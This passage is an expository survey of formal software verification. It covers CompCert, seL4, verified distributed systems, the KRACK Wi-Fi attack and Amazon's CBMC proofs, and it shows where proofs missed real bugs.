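The call `last(a, 10)` is worse because it reads an eleventh element, which does not exist. The C standard makes this undefined behaviour, so a compiler may produce a program that does anything. The theorem guarantees nothing from that point on. The program might return whatever lies next to the array in memory, or crash.

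The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, according to *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011). Compilers exploit undefined behaviour to produce faster code, since they can ignore any case in which it would occur. For example, signed overflow is undefined, and Yang and colleagues found that recent versions of GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler treated `(x+1) > x` as always true, even though they computed the largest integer plus one as the smallest integer, which makes the comparison false. They also describe a routine rewrite in Google's Native Client, a system for running untrusted code safely, that introduced an undefined shift operation. This allowed the compiler to turn a security check into an instruction that did nothing.

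The C standard leaves signed integer overflow undefined, whereas CompCert's definition of C makes signed integers wrap around. CompCert cannot similarly define the result of a read outside an array. Programmers who want its correctness theorem to apply must therefore show separately, by a proof or with an analysis tool, that their source code never performs such undefined operations.

### Testing compilers with random programs

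Yang and colleagues, at the University of Utah, spent three years looking for compiler bugs by fuzzing, or testing with very many automatically generated inputs. Their tool, Csmith, builds C programs piece by piece. It chooses each statement and expression at random from a grammar of C, and drops a piece if an analysis finds that it could make the program's meaning unclear. It also inserts checks that run with the program, for example to keep array positions in range and prevent arithmetic overflow.

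This care was necessary because the experiment detected errors by comparing compilers. Each generated program ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its global variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the checksums. If a program has only one meaning, different checksums prove that at least one compiler is wrong, and with three or more compilers, the one whose checksum differs from the rest is probably at fault. The researchers did not need to know the correct output in advance. The method would miss an error that all the compilers shared, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

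"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) describes tests of eleven compilers that led to reports of more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release until they are fixed. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. A version of GCC shipped with Ubuntu Linux compiled a comparison so that 1 was greater than 255. Turning off optimisation, a common precaution, did not remove all the errors.

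CompCert was one of the eleven, and its first wrong-code bug appeared in this function:

```c
int bar(unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }
```

The expression `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and the function should return 1. CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC processors produced code that returned 0, as if the comparison treated −1 as the unsigned number 4,294,967,295. This bug and five similar ones were in the unverified front end, which reads C and works out the types of expressions. Leroy later extended the proof to include these type conversions.

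Two other bugs involved functions that needed a lot of memory. CompCert generated an instruction with an offset of −44,432, but the instruction has only 16 bits for the offset, which cannot go below −32,768. CompCert's mathematical model of the PowerPC had no such limit, so the proof held for the model but not for the real processor. The binary search proof had similarly ignored the limited range of Java's `int`. In CompCert's case, the assembler, which turns assembly text into machine code, rejected the result, so no user could have run it.

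Csmith concentrates on the middle of a compiler, where most optimisations take place. Yang and colleagues found it striking that about six years of processor time spent testing CompCert revealed no bugs there, although every other compiler they tested had them. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors.

In 1979, De Millo and colleagues had asked for this evidence comparing proof with ordinary testing. Csmith found hundreds of errors in the other compilers, even though they already had large test suites. However, Csmith did not generate strings, floating-point numbers, recursion or requests for memory at run time, so the experiment tested only part of what CompCert compiles.

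### The unproved parts

A decade later, Monniaux and Boulmé examined everything that CompCert's proof takes for granted. They knew the code well, having helped to develop CompCert-KVX, an extended version for a processor called the KVX. Their study covers both versions:

| Part outside the proof | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Rocq's proof checking | About one critical bug a year in Rocq, but no known effect on CompCert |
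| Translation from Rocq to OCaml | None known to cause wrong code |
| OCaml code called from Rocq | None |
| Reading and simplifying C source | Wrong size for an array when two arrays had the same name |
| Formal definition of C | Some bit fields counted as undefined after the program had set them; no known wrong code |
| Expansion of pseudo-instructions | Wrong code for copying memory on four processor types; incomplete lists of overwritten registers |
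| Printing of assembly text | Operands in the wrong order; in CompCert-KVX, "and" printed instead of "nand" |
| Model of the processor | In CompCert-KVX, a wrong assumption about reads from invalid addresses |
| C library | None, though CompCert assumes that memory never runs out |

Most of the bugs were near the end of compilation. The verified part of CompCert produces a list of instructions in memory, which unverified OCaml code then prints as text. A mistake there can be as simple as one wrong word among hundreds of printing rules. The "nand" error survived until random testing exposed it, because few programs use that instruction.

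Some items in the list are pseudo-instructions, each standing for several real ones. The one for copying a block of memory had a faulty test for whether two registers were the same. On four types of processor, CompCert could therefore produce wrong code without reporting an error.

CompCert's incomplete register lists are the clearest example of how a proof can mislead. A pseudo-instruction may overwrite some registers while it works, and CompCert's specification has to list them. The lists were incomplete on three types of processor, but no wrong code resulted because CompCert kept nothing it still needed in the omitted registers. One of these registers held the address to which a function returns. A common optimisation skips saving this address in functions that call no others. If someone had added that optimisation for these processors, every proof would still have succeeded, but the compiled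 functions could have returned to the wrong place.

Monniaux and Boulmé found no bug in the verified parts. They write that CompCert has had many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers. That comparison somewhat overstates CompCert's advantage, since GCC and LLVM do much more and have many more users to find their mistakes. The Csmith experiment is fairer because it gave the compilers the same kind of test. Both studies indicate that proof removed the errors that were most common in other compilers' optimisations, and that the remaining errors were in code or specifications that nobody had proved.

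The location of the bugs also helps show what to improve. Monniaux and Boulmé observe that researchers have worked hard to remove the translation to OCaml from the trusted base, although no known CompCert bug came from it. They recommend systematic tests of the printing and expansion code, and above all a way to check the model of assembly language against real processors. This work is less interesting to logicians but would probably prevent more failures than removing the translation.

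CompCert's theorem is sound, but, as with VIPER, some short descriptions of it are too broad. The project's website describes verified compilers as "ruling out the possibility of compiler-introduced bugs". This is true of the verified steps, but users run the whole compiler, and the memory-copying bug was in practice a compiler-introduced bug.

### CompCert in 2025 and 2026

Since the Csmith experiment, CompCert has gained a verified parser (2014), a verified type checker (2015) and verified handling of bit fields (2021). But some new features were added without being verified. NewReleases' *Release 3.12* (2022) lists support for Duff's device, a C trick in which a program jumps into the middle of a loop. This support relies on an optional, unverified rewrite. CompCert also still needs an outside preprocessor, assembler and linker, according to the *Factsheet CompCert C Compiler* from AbsInt,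 the German company that sells CompCert. For some processors, AbsInt offers a separate tool that compares the final machine code with CompCert's assembly code.

Recent bug reports fit the earlier pattern. AbsInt's *CompCert 3.17*, the release notes for the February 2026 version, lists errors in how the front end handled `switch` cases and evaluated constant expressions. For 64-bit ARM processors, CompCert also sometimes generated memory address forms that the instructions do not support, a mistake similar to the 2011 PowerPC one. AbsInt's notes for the previous version, *CompCert 3.16*, mostly list corrections to how the compiler read unusual C source text.

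AbsInt's *CompCert Release 25.04* (2025) reports that an internal check failed on ARM functions with many floating-point arguments. Such a failure stops the compiler before it produces any code. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only successful compilations, but it is still a nuisance for anyone who needs to compile the function.

The strongest sign of industrial acceptance came in early 2026, when CompCert was approved for use on a flight computer of the ATR 42 and 72, two regional passenger aircraft. The vendor's announcement, reprinted as Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), describes this as the first time developers of critical avionics software could claim certification credit for using a compiler. Developers normally have to test the compiled code to show that it still has the properties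 they established for the source. The credit allows them to replace some of those tests with a proof about the source.

Testing still helps check CompCert itself. When AbsInt adopted a commercial suite of C tests in 2018, its chief executive, Christian Ferdinand, did not expect to find bugs in the verified code. AbsInt explained that it wanted to gain confidence that the formal definition of C was right, since the whole proof depends on it.

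## The seL4 operating-system kernel

An error in an operating system's kernel can affect every program on the machine, because the kernel runs in the processor's most privileged mode, with unrestricted access to memory and devices. A microkernel limits this danger by keeping only a few mechanisms in that mode, such as switching between programs and passing messages. File systems, networking and device drivers run as ordinary programs, which the kernel isolates from one another.

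seL4 is a microkernel that researchers at the Australian institute NICTA designed with a proof in mind. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported a machine-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C implement an abstract specification of the kernel's behaviour. To their knowledge it was the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose kernel. The UCLA Secure Unix project of the late 1970s had finished 90 percent of its specification but only 20 percent of its proofs after five person-years, and the simplifications that made the proofs feasible had slowed its kernel by a factor of ten.

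seL4 was about as fast as similar kernels. It could pass a message in 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for hand-written assembly code in a related kernel, although the optimised code behind that figure was not yet part of the proof. The programmers did make concessions elsewhere. They avoided `goto` and calls through function pointers, and they kept interrupts off during most kernel operations, so that the proof did not have to consider an interruption after every instruction.

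### Refinement

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines what each operation does. The executable specification adds how each operation works, including the data structures it uses. A tool generated this specification from a prototype in the functional language Haskell. The third description is the C code, which the programmers wrote by hand for speed. Using the proof assistant Isabelle, the team proved that each lower description refines the one above it, meaning that the upper one permits everything the lower one can do.

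The scheduler, which decides what runs next, is a simple example. In the abstract specification, it may pick any thread (a sequence of instructions within a program) that is ready, or leave the processor idle. In the executable specification, it searches queues in order of priority and takes the first ready thread. The C code does the same with arrays and pointers, and its choice is always one the abstract specification permits.

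To prove refinement for every operation, the team defined a relation R between the states of two descriptions. R(σ, s) holds if the abstract state σ and the concrete state s represent the same situation, for instance if a set in σ contains the same threads as a linked list in s. They then had to prove this for every possible step:

If R(σ, s) holds and the lower description can go from s to s′, then the upper one can go from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

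If the two descriptions start in related states, induction shows that they always stay related, just as a loop invariant holds after every iteration. In the model, user programs can arbitrarily change any memory they have access to between kernel operations, so the theorem also covers malicious programs.

The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. Any Hoare triple proved about the abstract specification therefore holds for the C code. Klein and colleagues' proof also shows that, under its assumptions, the kernel never crashes, never follows a null pointer and always finishes a call from a user program.

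Refinement alone does not guarantee useful scheduling. A scheduler that always left the processor idle would satisfy seL4's abstract specification. The actual scheduler runs threads in order of priority because the C code also follows the executable specification, which fixes that order. Refinement can also fail to preserve confidentiality, which therefore needs a separate proof. If a specification permits either of two threads to run next, an implementation could choose between them according to a secret value and so reveal it. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, describes the later proofs that the kernel can enforce confidentiality, integrity (no program changes data without permission) and availability (no program can deny others their resources).

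Klein and colleagues acknowledged that a cynic could say their proof only showed that the code had the same bugs as the specification, an objection similar to one Joshua Turner had made in 1979. They answered that people can examine the abstract specification more easily than the C code because it is a third of the size when both are written in the same notation, and it uses simpler concepts such as sets and trees.

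### What the proof found and what it cost

Student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its proof began in earnest. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were typing mistakes, misreadings of the specification or places that somebody had forgotten to update. For example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but one piece of code compared the result with zero. Many of these mistakes could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

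None of the 144 bugs was a flaw in an algorithm, because the proof relating the two specifications had already exposed those flaws. That earlier proof led to about 500 changes, roughly half of which fixed bugs such as missing checks on input from user programs.

The students were using the kernel for their own projects, so the figures 16 and 144 do not show how proof compares with thorough testing. But the first stage also exposed a surprising number of simple typing errors in the executable specification, which the team had tested relatively well.

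Designing and programming the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse and 11 into seL4 itself. It was 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C. Klein and colleagues estimated that proving a similar kernel correct would take only 6 person-years. They also cited an industry rule of thumb that a high level of security certification costs $10,000 per line. At that rate, certifying seL4 would have cost $87 million and guaranteed less than the proof did. The proof was cheap by that standard, but most software never undergoes such certification.

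### The assumptions, and the bugs behind them

Klein and colleagues listed the assumptions behind their proof. The seL4 Foundation, which now maintains the kernel, publishes a current list that also covers direct memory access, which lets devices such as network cards write to memory without going through the processor.

| Assumption | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The C compiler is correct | Unnecessary where a proof covers the compiled code |
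| The hand-written assembly code is correct (600 lines in 2009) | Remains |
| The boot code puts the kernel into a proper initial state (about 1,200 lines) | Remains |
| The kernel manages caches and address-translation hardware correctly | Remains |
| The processor works as specified | Remains |
| Devices with direct memory access write only where they should | Remains |

The proof of seL4's C code left a serious gap because it didn't cover the compiler. seL4's developers use GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and might interpret ambiguous parts of C differently from the proof. They closed the gap by checking GCC's output. According to Heiser's blog, microkerneldude, a tool chain translates both the C code and the compiled program into an intermediate language that represents their control flow, and automatic provers then check that the two versions behave alike. Unlike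 CompCert's proof, this check has to run again for each new version of the kernel.

Direct memory access could undermine all the other guarantees, since a faulty driver might tell a device to overwrite the kernel. Many computers have an IOMMU, which restricts where devices can write, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified versions takes it into account.

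In July 2026 one of the remaining assumptions turned out to be false. The proof assumes that cache operations do not affect the kernel's behaviour. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* notes that this is true if the kernel uses them correctly. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a case in which the kernel used them incorrectly. In seL4, a program needs a capability, a token that the kernel keeps for the program, for each object it uses. A program with a capability for a block of memory could remove the block's address mapping and then ask the kernel to perform a cache operation on the block. The kernel did not check whether the mapping still existed, so the processor raised a fault inside the kernel and the whole system crashed.

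This bug was in every earlier release for the affected 32-bit Arm processors, including the verified versions. The same release fixed an error in the code that switches between programs, which the proof also assumed was correct. That error could let one guest operating system's kernel alter a register belonging to another.

The theorem that the kernel never crashes was still valid, because it depended on an assumption that these bugs violated, but that is little help to a user whose machine has stopped. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the next release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of code that the proofs do not cover. The Foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting several of the problems.

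### Timing channels

A processor stores copies of recently used data in a cache, which it can read much faster than main memory. Programs that take turns on the processor share this cache, so what one program does affects how fast another runs.

Suppose program T holds a secret bit. It reads one address if the bit is 0 and a different address if the bit is 1. Program S has no permission to communicate with T, but it can fill the cache with its own data before T runs. T's read then pushes some of S's data out of the cache. When S runs again, it times each of its reads. The slow read reveals which part of the cache T used, and therefore the value of the bit.

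S never reads T's memory, so the leak does not contradict seL4's confidentiality theorem. The theorem concerns the values programs can read, and its model includes neither a clock nor the state of the cache. Heiser explains that processor instruction specifications deliberately omit timing, so a proof based on them cannot rule out such leaks.

Researchers at the University of New South Wales have developed a defence called time protection, which Sison (2026) describes in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*. The kernel divides the larger caches so that S and T never use the same part. It clears the caches inside the processor core whenever it switches between the two programs. Clearing them can take longer if T has changed more data, and this difference in timing would also leak information, so the kernel waits until a fixed time has passed before it lets S run.

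Proving that this defence works requires extending the model to account for caches and time. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) include a progress report from Sison, whose group was still working on the proof in September 2026. Their earlier approach had broken many of the existing correctness proofs, so they had to rethink it to remove the main cause of the breakage.

### Why proof effort grows faster than code

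About 80 percent of the work of relating seL4's two specifications went into invariants, of which the team proved more than 150. One is that every link in a list of threads points to a real thread. All kernel operations, even seemingly unrelated ones, must preserve every invariant, because a stray write anywhere could damage the list.

In a simplified count, a kernel with 10 operations and 10 invariants needs 100 proofs that an operation preserves an invariant. If both numbers double, it needs 400. Citing an empirical study by Daniel Matichuk and colleagues, Heiser similarly says that effort grows with the square of the specification's size.

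Dividing a system into independent modules would reduce the effort of verifying it. If a specification of size n requires effort proportional to n², then k separate modules of size n/k require effort proportional to k × (n/k)² = n²/k, so four modules would need a quarter of the effort. Heiser calls this estimate highly optimistic, because the modules' interfaces need specifications too. Modularity also helps little inside a microkernel, whose few functions depend heavily on each other.

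The same dependence determines what a change to the kernel costs. Klein and colleagues recorded three examples:

| Change | Size of the change | Effort to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A system call that combines several existing ones | One day of design and programming | Less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months of design and programming | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
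| Single-use capabilities for replying to messages | Less than 5 percent of the code | About one person-year |

The reply capabilities took a lot of work to verify for their size because they broke an assumption made throughout the kernel. Until then, the kernel had created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions. Now it had to do so while passing a message, when some of the conditions that the old proof relied on did not hold. By contrast, local optimisations that did not change the kernel's visible behaviour always took little work to re-verify.

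These figures partly support both sides of the 1979 dispute over changes to verified code. Maurer was right that most of a proof survives a careful change, and De Millo and colleagues were right that a small change can have large consequences.

Maintaining the proofs has become a permanent job. By 2026 they had grown to well over a million lines, for a kernel of 10,000 to 12,000 lines. The need to find funding can also delay the work. In 2018 researchers published the design of a major feature that lets critical and less critical tasks share a processor by strictly limiting each task's processor time. In 2022 Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, was still looking for money to finish the feature's proof. It completed the proof of functional correctness for one type of processor in 2026.

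### Linux and Hoare's question

Hoare's 1996 paper asked in its title, "How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?" Programs had grown far beyond anything researchers could verify, and most worked well enough to be useful. Hoare answered that software engineers had used the same methods as other engineers. They reviewed designs, tested for particular faults, corrected errors found in use, and added checks and safety margins. Formal methods had contributed mainly by giving programmers better concepts.

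Linux fits Hoare's description. Its developers rely on review, testing and reports from a huge number of users. A full proof would be infeasible with the methods used for seL4. Heiser cites a 2025 count of 40 million lines in Linux, about 4,600 times the size of seL4 in 2009. At 11 person-years per 8,700 lines, a proof would take about 50,000 person-years, or more than 200 million if effort grew with the square of size. These estimates are crude, since much of Linux consists of separate drivers that any one computer never uses, but even a hundredth of the lower figure, 500 person-years, would be a very large project.

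Heiser also cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, which would give Linux between 40,000 and 120,000 bugs. Most users rarely notice them, because testing and repair remove the bugs that people meet most often. A bug that needs an unusual sequence of events can remain for years without affecting anyone.

But an attacker will look for exactly those sequences. Heiser counts about ten critical vulnerabilities a year in Linux, and AI has made finding them easier. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system. In a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic says the model gained extra privileges on Linux by exploiting subtle errors in the timing of concurrent operations. These are the company's own claims about its product. If they are broadly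 right, Hoare's explanation holds for reliability in ordinary use but is much less reassuring about security.

Comparing seL4 with Linux is also unfair in one respect, because Linux does much more. seL4 has no file system, networking or general device drivers, so its users must add them. A common solution is to run Linux as a guest on seL4. The guest still has all its bugs, but seL4 prevents them from affecting critical programs running beside it. Systems based on seL4 have protected experimental aircraft, and the Chinese company NIO has used the kernel in production cars since 2024.

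### The proofs in 2026

"seL4 is verified" is true only of particular versions on particular processors. In 2024 the seL4 Foundation counted proofs for 18 of the kernel's 32 configurations. The Foundation's list of verified configurations and its later news give this picture for the main processor families:

| Processor | Properties proved for at least one configuration |
|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, correctness of the compiled code |
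| 64-bit Arm | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality; functional correctness with processor-time limits |
| 64-bit x86 | Functional correctness, without the optimised path for messages |

The list includes correctness of the compiled code only for 32-bit Arm, although Heiser writes that the checking tools also connect to the formal specification of RISC-V. Work on these tools resumed in 2026 with Foundation funding.

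Unverified versions of seL4 can have ordinary C bugs. Release 14.0.0 fixed a crash that had affected unverified x86 versions since release 4.0.0 (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release*, 2025). Release 16.0.0 fixed a worse bug, also in an unverified x86 version, that let a malicious guest and the program managing it run their own code with the kernel's privileges.

All the proofs are for a kernel running on a single processor core, though most modern processors have several. With several cores, another core might change data between any two instructions, and the proof would have to allow for every such change. seL4's existing multicore version avoids much of this with a lock that lets only one core use the kernel at a time. Guangtao Zhu, of the University of New South Wales, reported at the 2026 summit that this lock can add about 50 percent overhead to critical operations. The alternative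 is a multikernel, which runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core and needs no lock inside the kernel. Its verification is in progress.

No published work yet shows that AI tools have reduced the cost of seL4's own proofs. At the same summit, Martin Dehnel-Wild of the company Kry10 argued that AI was rapidly making formal methods easier to adopt, and John Hatcliff of Kansas State University presented AI agents that help write and verify components to run on seL4. Neither abstract includes cost figures. In 2026, AI agents wrote large proofs about other software, but the seL4 documentation still described verification as slower than writing the code.

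## Bugs in verified distributed systems, the Wi-Fi handshake and an Amazon library

seL4's proofs are about a single computer. In a distributed system, several computers share a task by exchanging messages, so the programmer has to allow for messages that arrive late, twice or never, and for machines that crash halfway through an operation. There are too many combinations to test, which makes these systems good candidates for proof. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three that already had machine-checked proofs:

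| System | What it does | What its developers set out to prove | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | Keeps copies of a service in step, using the MultiPaxos protocol | Linearizability, and that the system keeps making progress | 34,000 lines of Dafny and C# |
| Verdi | Does the same with the Raft protocol | Linearizability | 54,000 lines of Coq and OCaml |
| Chapar | Stores values under names on several servers | Causal consistency | 20,000 lines of Coq and OCaml |

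A group of servers is linearizable if each request appears to take effect at a single moment between when the client sends it and when the client receives the answer, as if there were only one server. Causal consistency is weaker and requires only that a client who sees an update can also see every earlier update that may have led to it.

The researchers read each system's code, specifications and documentation, listed the developers' assumptions, and looked for ways those assumptions could fail. They tested the running servers with a fuzzer that reordered and duplicated packets, interrupted disk writes and made system calls fail. When they found a bug in one system, they checked the other two for it, and they also looked for bugs known from unverified systems.

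The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system by sending packets and writing files. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications. Of the eleven shim-layer bugs, five involved communication, three the disk, and three limits on memory or packet size. Nine could make a server crash or hang.

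### A packet that arrives twice

One of Chapar's bugs shows how a correct proof can fail to protect a running system. Fonseca and colleagues produced it with three clients, each connected to a different server:

1. Client A stores the value "NA" under the name `key`.
2. Client A replaces it with "Request".
3. Client B reads `key`, gets "Request", and stores "Reply" under the name `key-effect`.
4. The network delivers a second copy of the packet from step 1 to client C's server.
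5. Client C reads `key-effect` and gets "Reply", then reads `key` and gets "NA".

Client C can see the reply but not the request that led to it, which violates causal consistency.

Chapar has a check that should keep updates in order. Each update carries a record of the updates it depends on, and a server applies it only after applying all of those. But the duplicate of "NA" passes this check because the server has already applied everything it depends on, so the server applies "NA" again and overwrites "Request".

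The algorithm that Chapar implements was designed for a reliable network, but Chapar's servers exchanged updates over UDP, a basic internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. Servers did not resend lost packets, so clients of a server that missed an update never saw it, and might not see later updates that depended on it.

When Fonseca and colleagues reported these bugs, Chapar's developers answered that Chapar guarantees causal consistency if the network has the properties their model requires. That is true, but UDP lacks those properties, so the proof did not help here. The developers suggested several repairs, including replacing UDP and adding acknowledgements.

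Verdi lost data because of how it saved periodic snapshots of its state to disk. It erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely written, so a crash between the two steps destroyed both. Another Verdi bug was in code that Coq had generated from the verified part. When a server that had been offline was more than 500,000 requests behind, a recursive function that listed the missing requests ran out of stack memory and crashed the leader. The function was logically correct, but the proof did not cover how much memory it would need.

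### A crashed prover that counted as a success

The worst tool bug was in NuBuild, the program that IronFleet's developers used to run the Dafny verifier on each file. Dafny relies on a separate automatic prover called Z3. After checking a file, Dafny printed a line with the number of errors found and, if Z3 had crashed, a second line reporting the crash. NuBuild read only the first line. A crashed prover finds no errors, so when Z3 crashed, NuBuild would report success and build any program, even one containing the assertion "false".

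Fonseca and colleagues noticed this because the copy of Z3 supplied with IronFleet, a 64-bit program packaged with 32-bit libraries, could not start. The fault could also occur intermittently, for instance if one machine in a cluster ran out of memory during a long verification. The fix was to check for the crash message first. In 1979 De Millo and colleagues had worried that programmers would rely on the message "VERIFIED", but they had assumed that there would be a proof.

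IronFleet's specification also did not require the server to detect duplicate requests. If a client sends "add 1 to the counter" and receives no answer, it sends the request again, and the server should add 1 only once. IronFleet did this correctly, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the feature, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew of the omission and that linearizability, as they understood it, does not include this guarantee. They added a comment to the source code to make this clear. A programmer who thought linearizability did include it could have built a counter that added 1 twice for the same request.

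### What eight months of searching did not find

During the study, which took more than eight months, the researchers looked specifically for mistakes in how the three systems implemented their protocols and found none. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems (LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra) and counted 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system.

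Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the bug totals of the verified and unverified systems. The unverified systems have many more features and users, and their bugs came from public reports, not from a search by the researchers. The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is still good evidence for the proofs, because protocols are the hardest part of a distributed system to get right. Fonseca and colleagues attribute this absence to redundancy. A single mistake is enough to cause a bug in the shim layer, but a verified component can violate a proved property only if a mistake in the specification or the verifier happens to hide a mistake in the code.

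As in CompCert, most of the bugs were at the interface between verified and unverified code. The components at this interface, called the shim layer, typically had only a few hundred lines, so they can be tested thoroughly. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no bugs in its shim layer. The researchers built testing tools that detect 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed the tools after finding these bugs, so the figure doesn't measure how many unknown bugs the tools would catch.

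### The Wi-Fi handshake

A programmer could have avoided Chapar's bug by choosing a network protocol that met the algorithm's requirements. The Wi-Fi weakness disclosed in 2017 was in the standard itself, so even a correct implementation was likely to have it.

Most protected Wi-Fi networks at the time used a security protocol called WPA2. When a phone joins such a network, it and the access point already share a secret, usually derived from the password. They exchange four messages, called the 4-way handshake, in which each side contributes a random number. Both sides compute a fresh session key from the secret and the two numbers. After the phone receives the third message, it installs the key, meaning that it starts encrypting with it, and sends the fourth message as confirmation.

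*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) analysed the standard's authentication and key-exchange protocols, including this handshake. Formal analysis had established that the session key stays secret and that the phone and the access point can each be sure of the other's identity. Other researchers had proved the encryption protocol secure.

To encrypt a packet, the phone uses the session key and the packet's number to generate a string of bits, the keystream K. It then sends M ⊕ K, where M is the message and ⊕ gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. The packet number goes up by one each time, so every packet should have a different keystream.

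Mathy Vanhoef discovered how to make a phone reuse keystreams. An attacker within radio range blocks the fourth message of the Wi-Fi handshake. The access point receives no confirmation, so it sends the third message again, as the standard requires. The phone then installs the same key a second time, which resets the packet number to its starting value. As a result, the phone encrypts the next packets with keystreams it has already used.

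Suppose the phone encrypts two messages, 0110 and 0011, with the same keystream, 1011. The attacker intercepts 0110 ⊕ 1011 = 1101 and 0011 ⊕ 1011 = 1000. Much network traffic is predictable, so the attacker can often guess the first message. Then 1101 ⊕ 0110 gives the keystream, 1011, and 1000 ⊕ 1011 gives the second message, 0011.

This is called a key reinstallation attack, or KRACK. The attacker learns neither the password nor the session key and cannot forge handshake messages, so both properties proved about the handshake still hold. The formal models did not include key installation, so they could not express the requirement that a device install each key only once. The encryption was secure only if no packet number was repeated under the same key, and the analysis of the handshake did not guarantee that. Vanhoef (2017) said in a conference talk, *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, that nobody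 had proved the handshake and the encryption secure in combination.

The result was worse on some versions of Linux and Android. A remark in the standard suggested that a device erase the key from memory after installing it. When the third message arrived again, these devices replaced the still-secret negotiated key with the erased one, which was all zeros.

Vanhoef found the problem while rereading the source code of the operating system OpenBSD. He noticed the call that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice. Manufacturers could fix their devices by making sure they installed the key only once, without changing the handshake messages. A model that included both the handshake and the encryption could have exposed the attack, but only if its builders had thought to model key installation.

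### Specifications written in C

Amazon's aws-c-common is a C library of basic data structures, such as lists, strings and hash tables. Other Amazon libraries depend on it, including one for encryption. Amazon's engineers check it with CBMC, a bounded model checker. CBMC translates a piece of C code and a property into a logical formula, with limits on sizes such as the length of a list, and searches for an input that violates the property. If there is none, the property holds for every input within those limits.

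The engineers write the specifications in C too. Each of the 169 "unit proofs" creates an arbitrary input, uses `assume` to state the precondition, calls one function and uses `assert` to state the postcondition. Programmers can read and maintain them without learning a new notation, and CBMC checks them again whenever the code changes. But specifications in C can contain the same mistakes as any other C code. Priya, Zhou and colleagues (*Verifying Verified Code*, 2021) spent a year adapting all 169 proofs for another model checker, SeaHorn, and 153 of them for KLEE, a tool that explores the paths through a program. They found that several of the proofs were wrong.

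One was in the proof for a function that swaps two elements of a priority queue. Reduced to its essentials, the mistake looked like this:

```c
if (a < (b - 5) && a >= (b + 5))
    assert(c > 0);
```

Leaving overflow aside, no number is both less than b − 5 and at least b + 5. The programmer wrote "and" (`&&`) instead of "or", so the assertion never runs, and the model checker correctly reports that it never fails.

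A property that holds only because nothing ever tests it is vacuously true. For example, the Hoare triple {false} S {Q} is true for every program S and postcondition Q, because no run can start in a state where "false" holds. To detect vacuity, Priya and colleagues checked whether a run could reach each assertion. The mistake in the priority queue had been there for at least two years. CBMC's coverage report showed that the check never ran, but apparently nobody noticed. Such reports are hard to interpret because some lines never run for legitimate reasons.

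Another proof covered a function that multiplies two 64-bit numbers and reports an error if the result is too large, but the proof's assertion tested whether their *sum* was too large. If both numbers are 2^40, their product, 2^80, does not fit into 64 bits, but their sum, 2^41, does, so the assertion would fail even though the function was right. CBMC missed this because the engineers had restricted one number to 0 or the largest possible value to save time, and the faulty assertion happens to hold for those two values. SeaHorn was fast enough to do without the restriction and found a counterexample.

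Amazon's correction made the assertion use CBMC's own overflow test. However, compiling the library for CBMC also replaces the multiplication function with a call to that test. The corrected proof therefore compares the test with itself and checks none of the code that customers run.

To keep a proof manageable, engineers often replace a function that the code under test calls with a short stand-in. In the hash-table proofs, this also hid an error in the specification's precondition, which allowed impossible tables, such as one with two occupied slots and an entry count of 1. The stand-in for deleting an entry did not reduce the count, so the error had no visible effect. When Priya and colleagues used the real function instead, the count could become negative. Deleting both entries from the example table gives −1.

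The most consequential error was in the definition of a valid byte buffer, a block of memory with a capacity and a current length. The definition used the length where it should have used the capacity, so it accepted a buffer with a nonzero capacity but no memory allocated to it. The researchers found this when they allowed requests for memory to fail. After they reported it, Amazon reviewed all its CBMC proofs and fixed many similar problems.

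Priya and colleagues report finding no new bugs in the library itself, which suggests that the faulty specifications had done little harm. However, their appendix describes a function that checks whether a block of memory contains only zeros. It breaks a C rule about accessing memory and could return the wrong answer, though they did not know whether this ever happened in practice. CBMC had never analysed the function because Amazon had given CBMC a different version of it.

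### Bugs found in models

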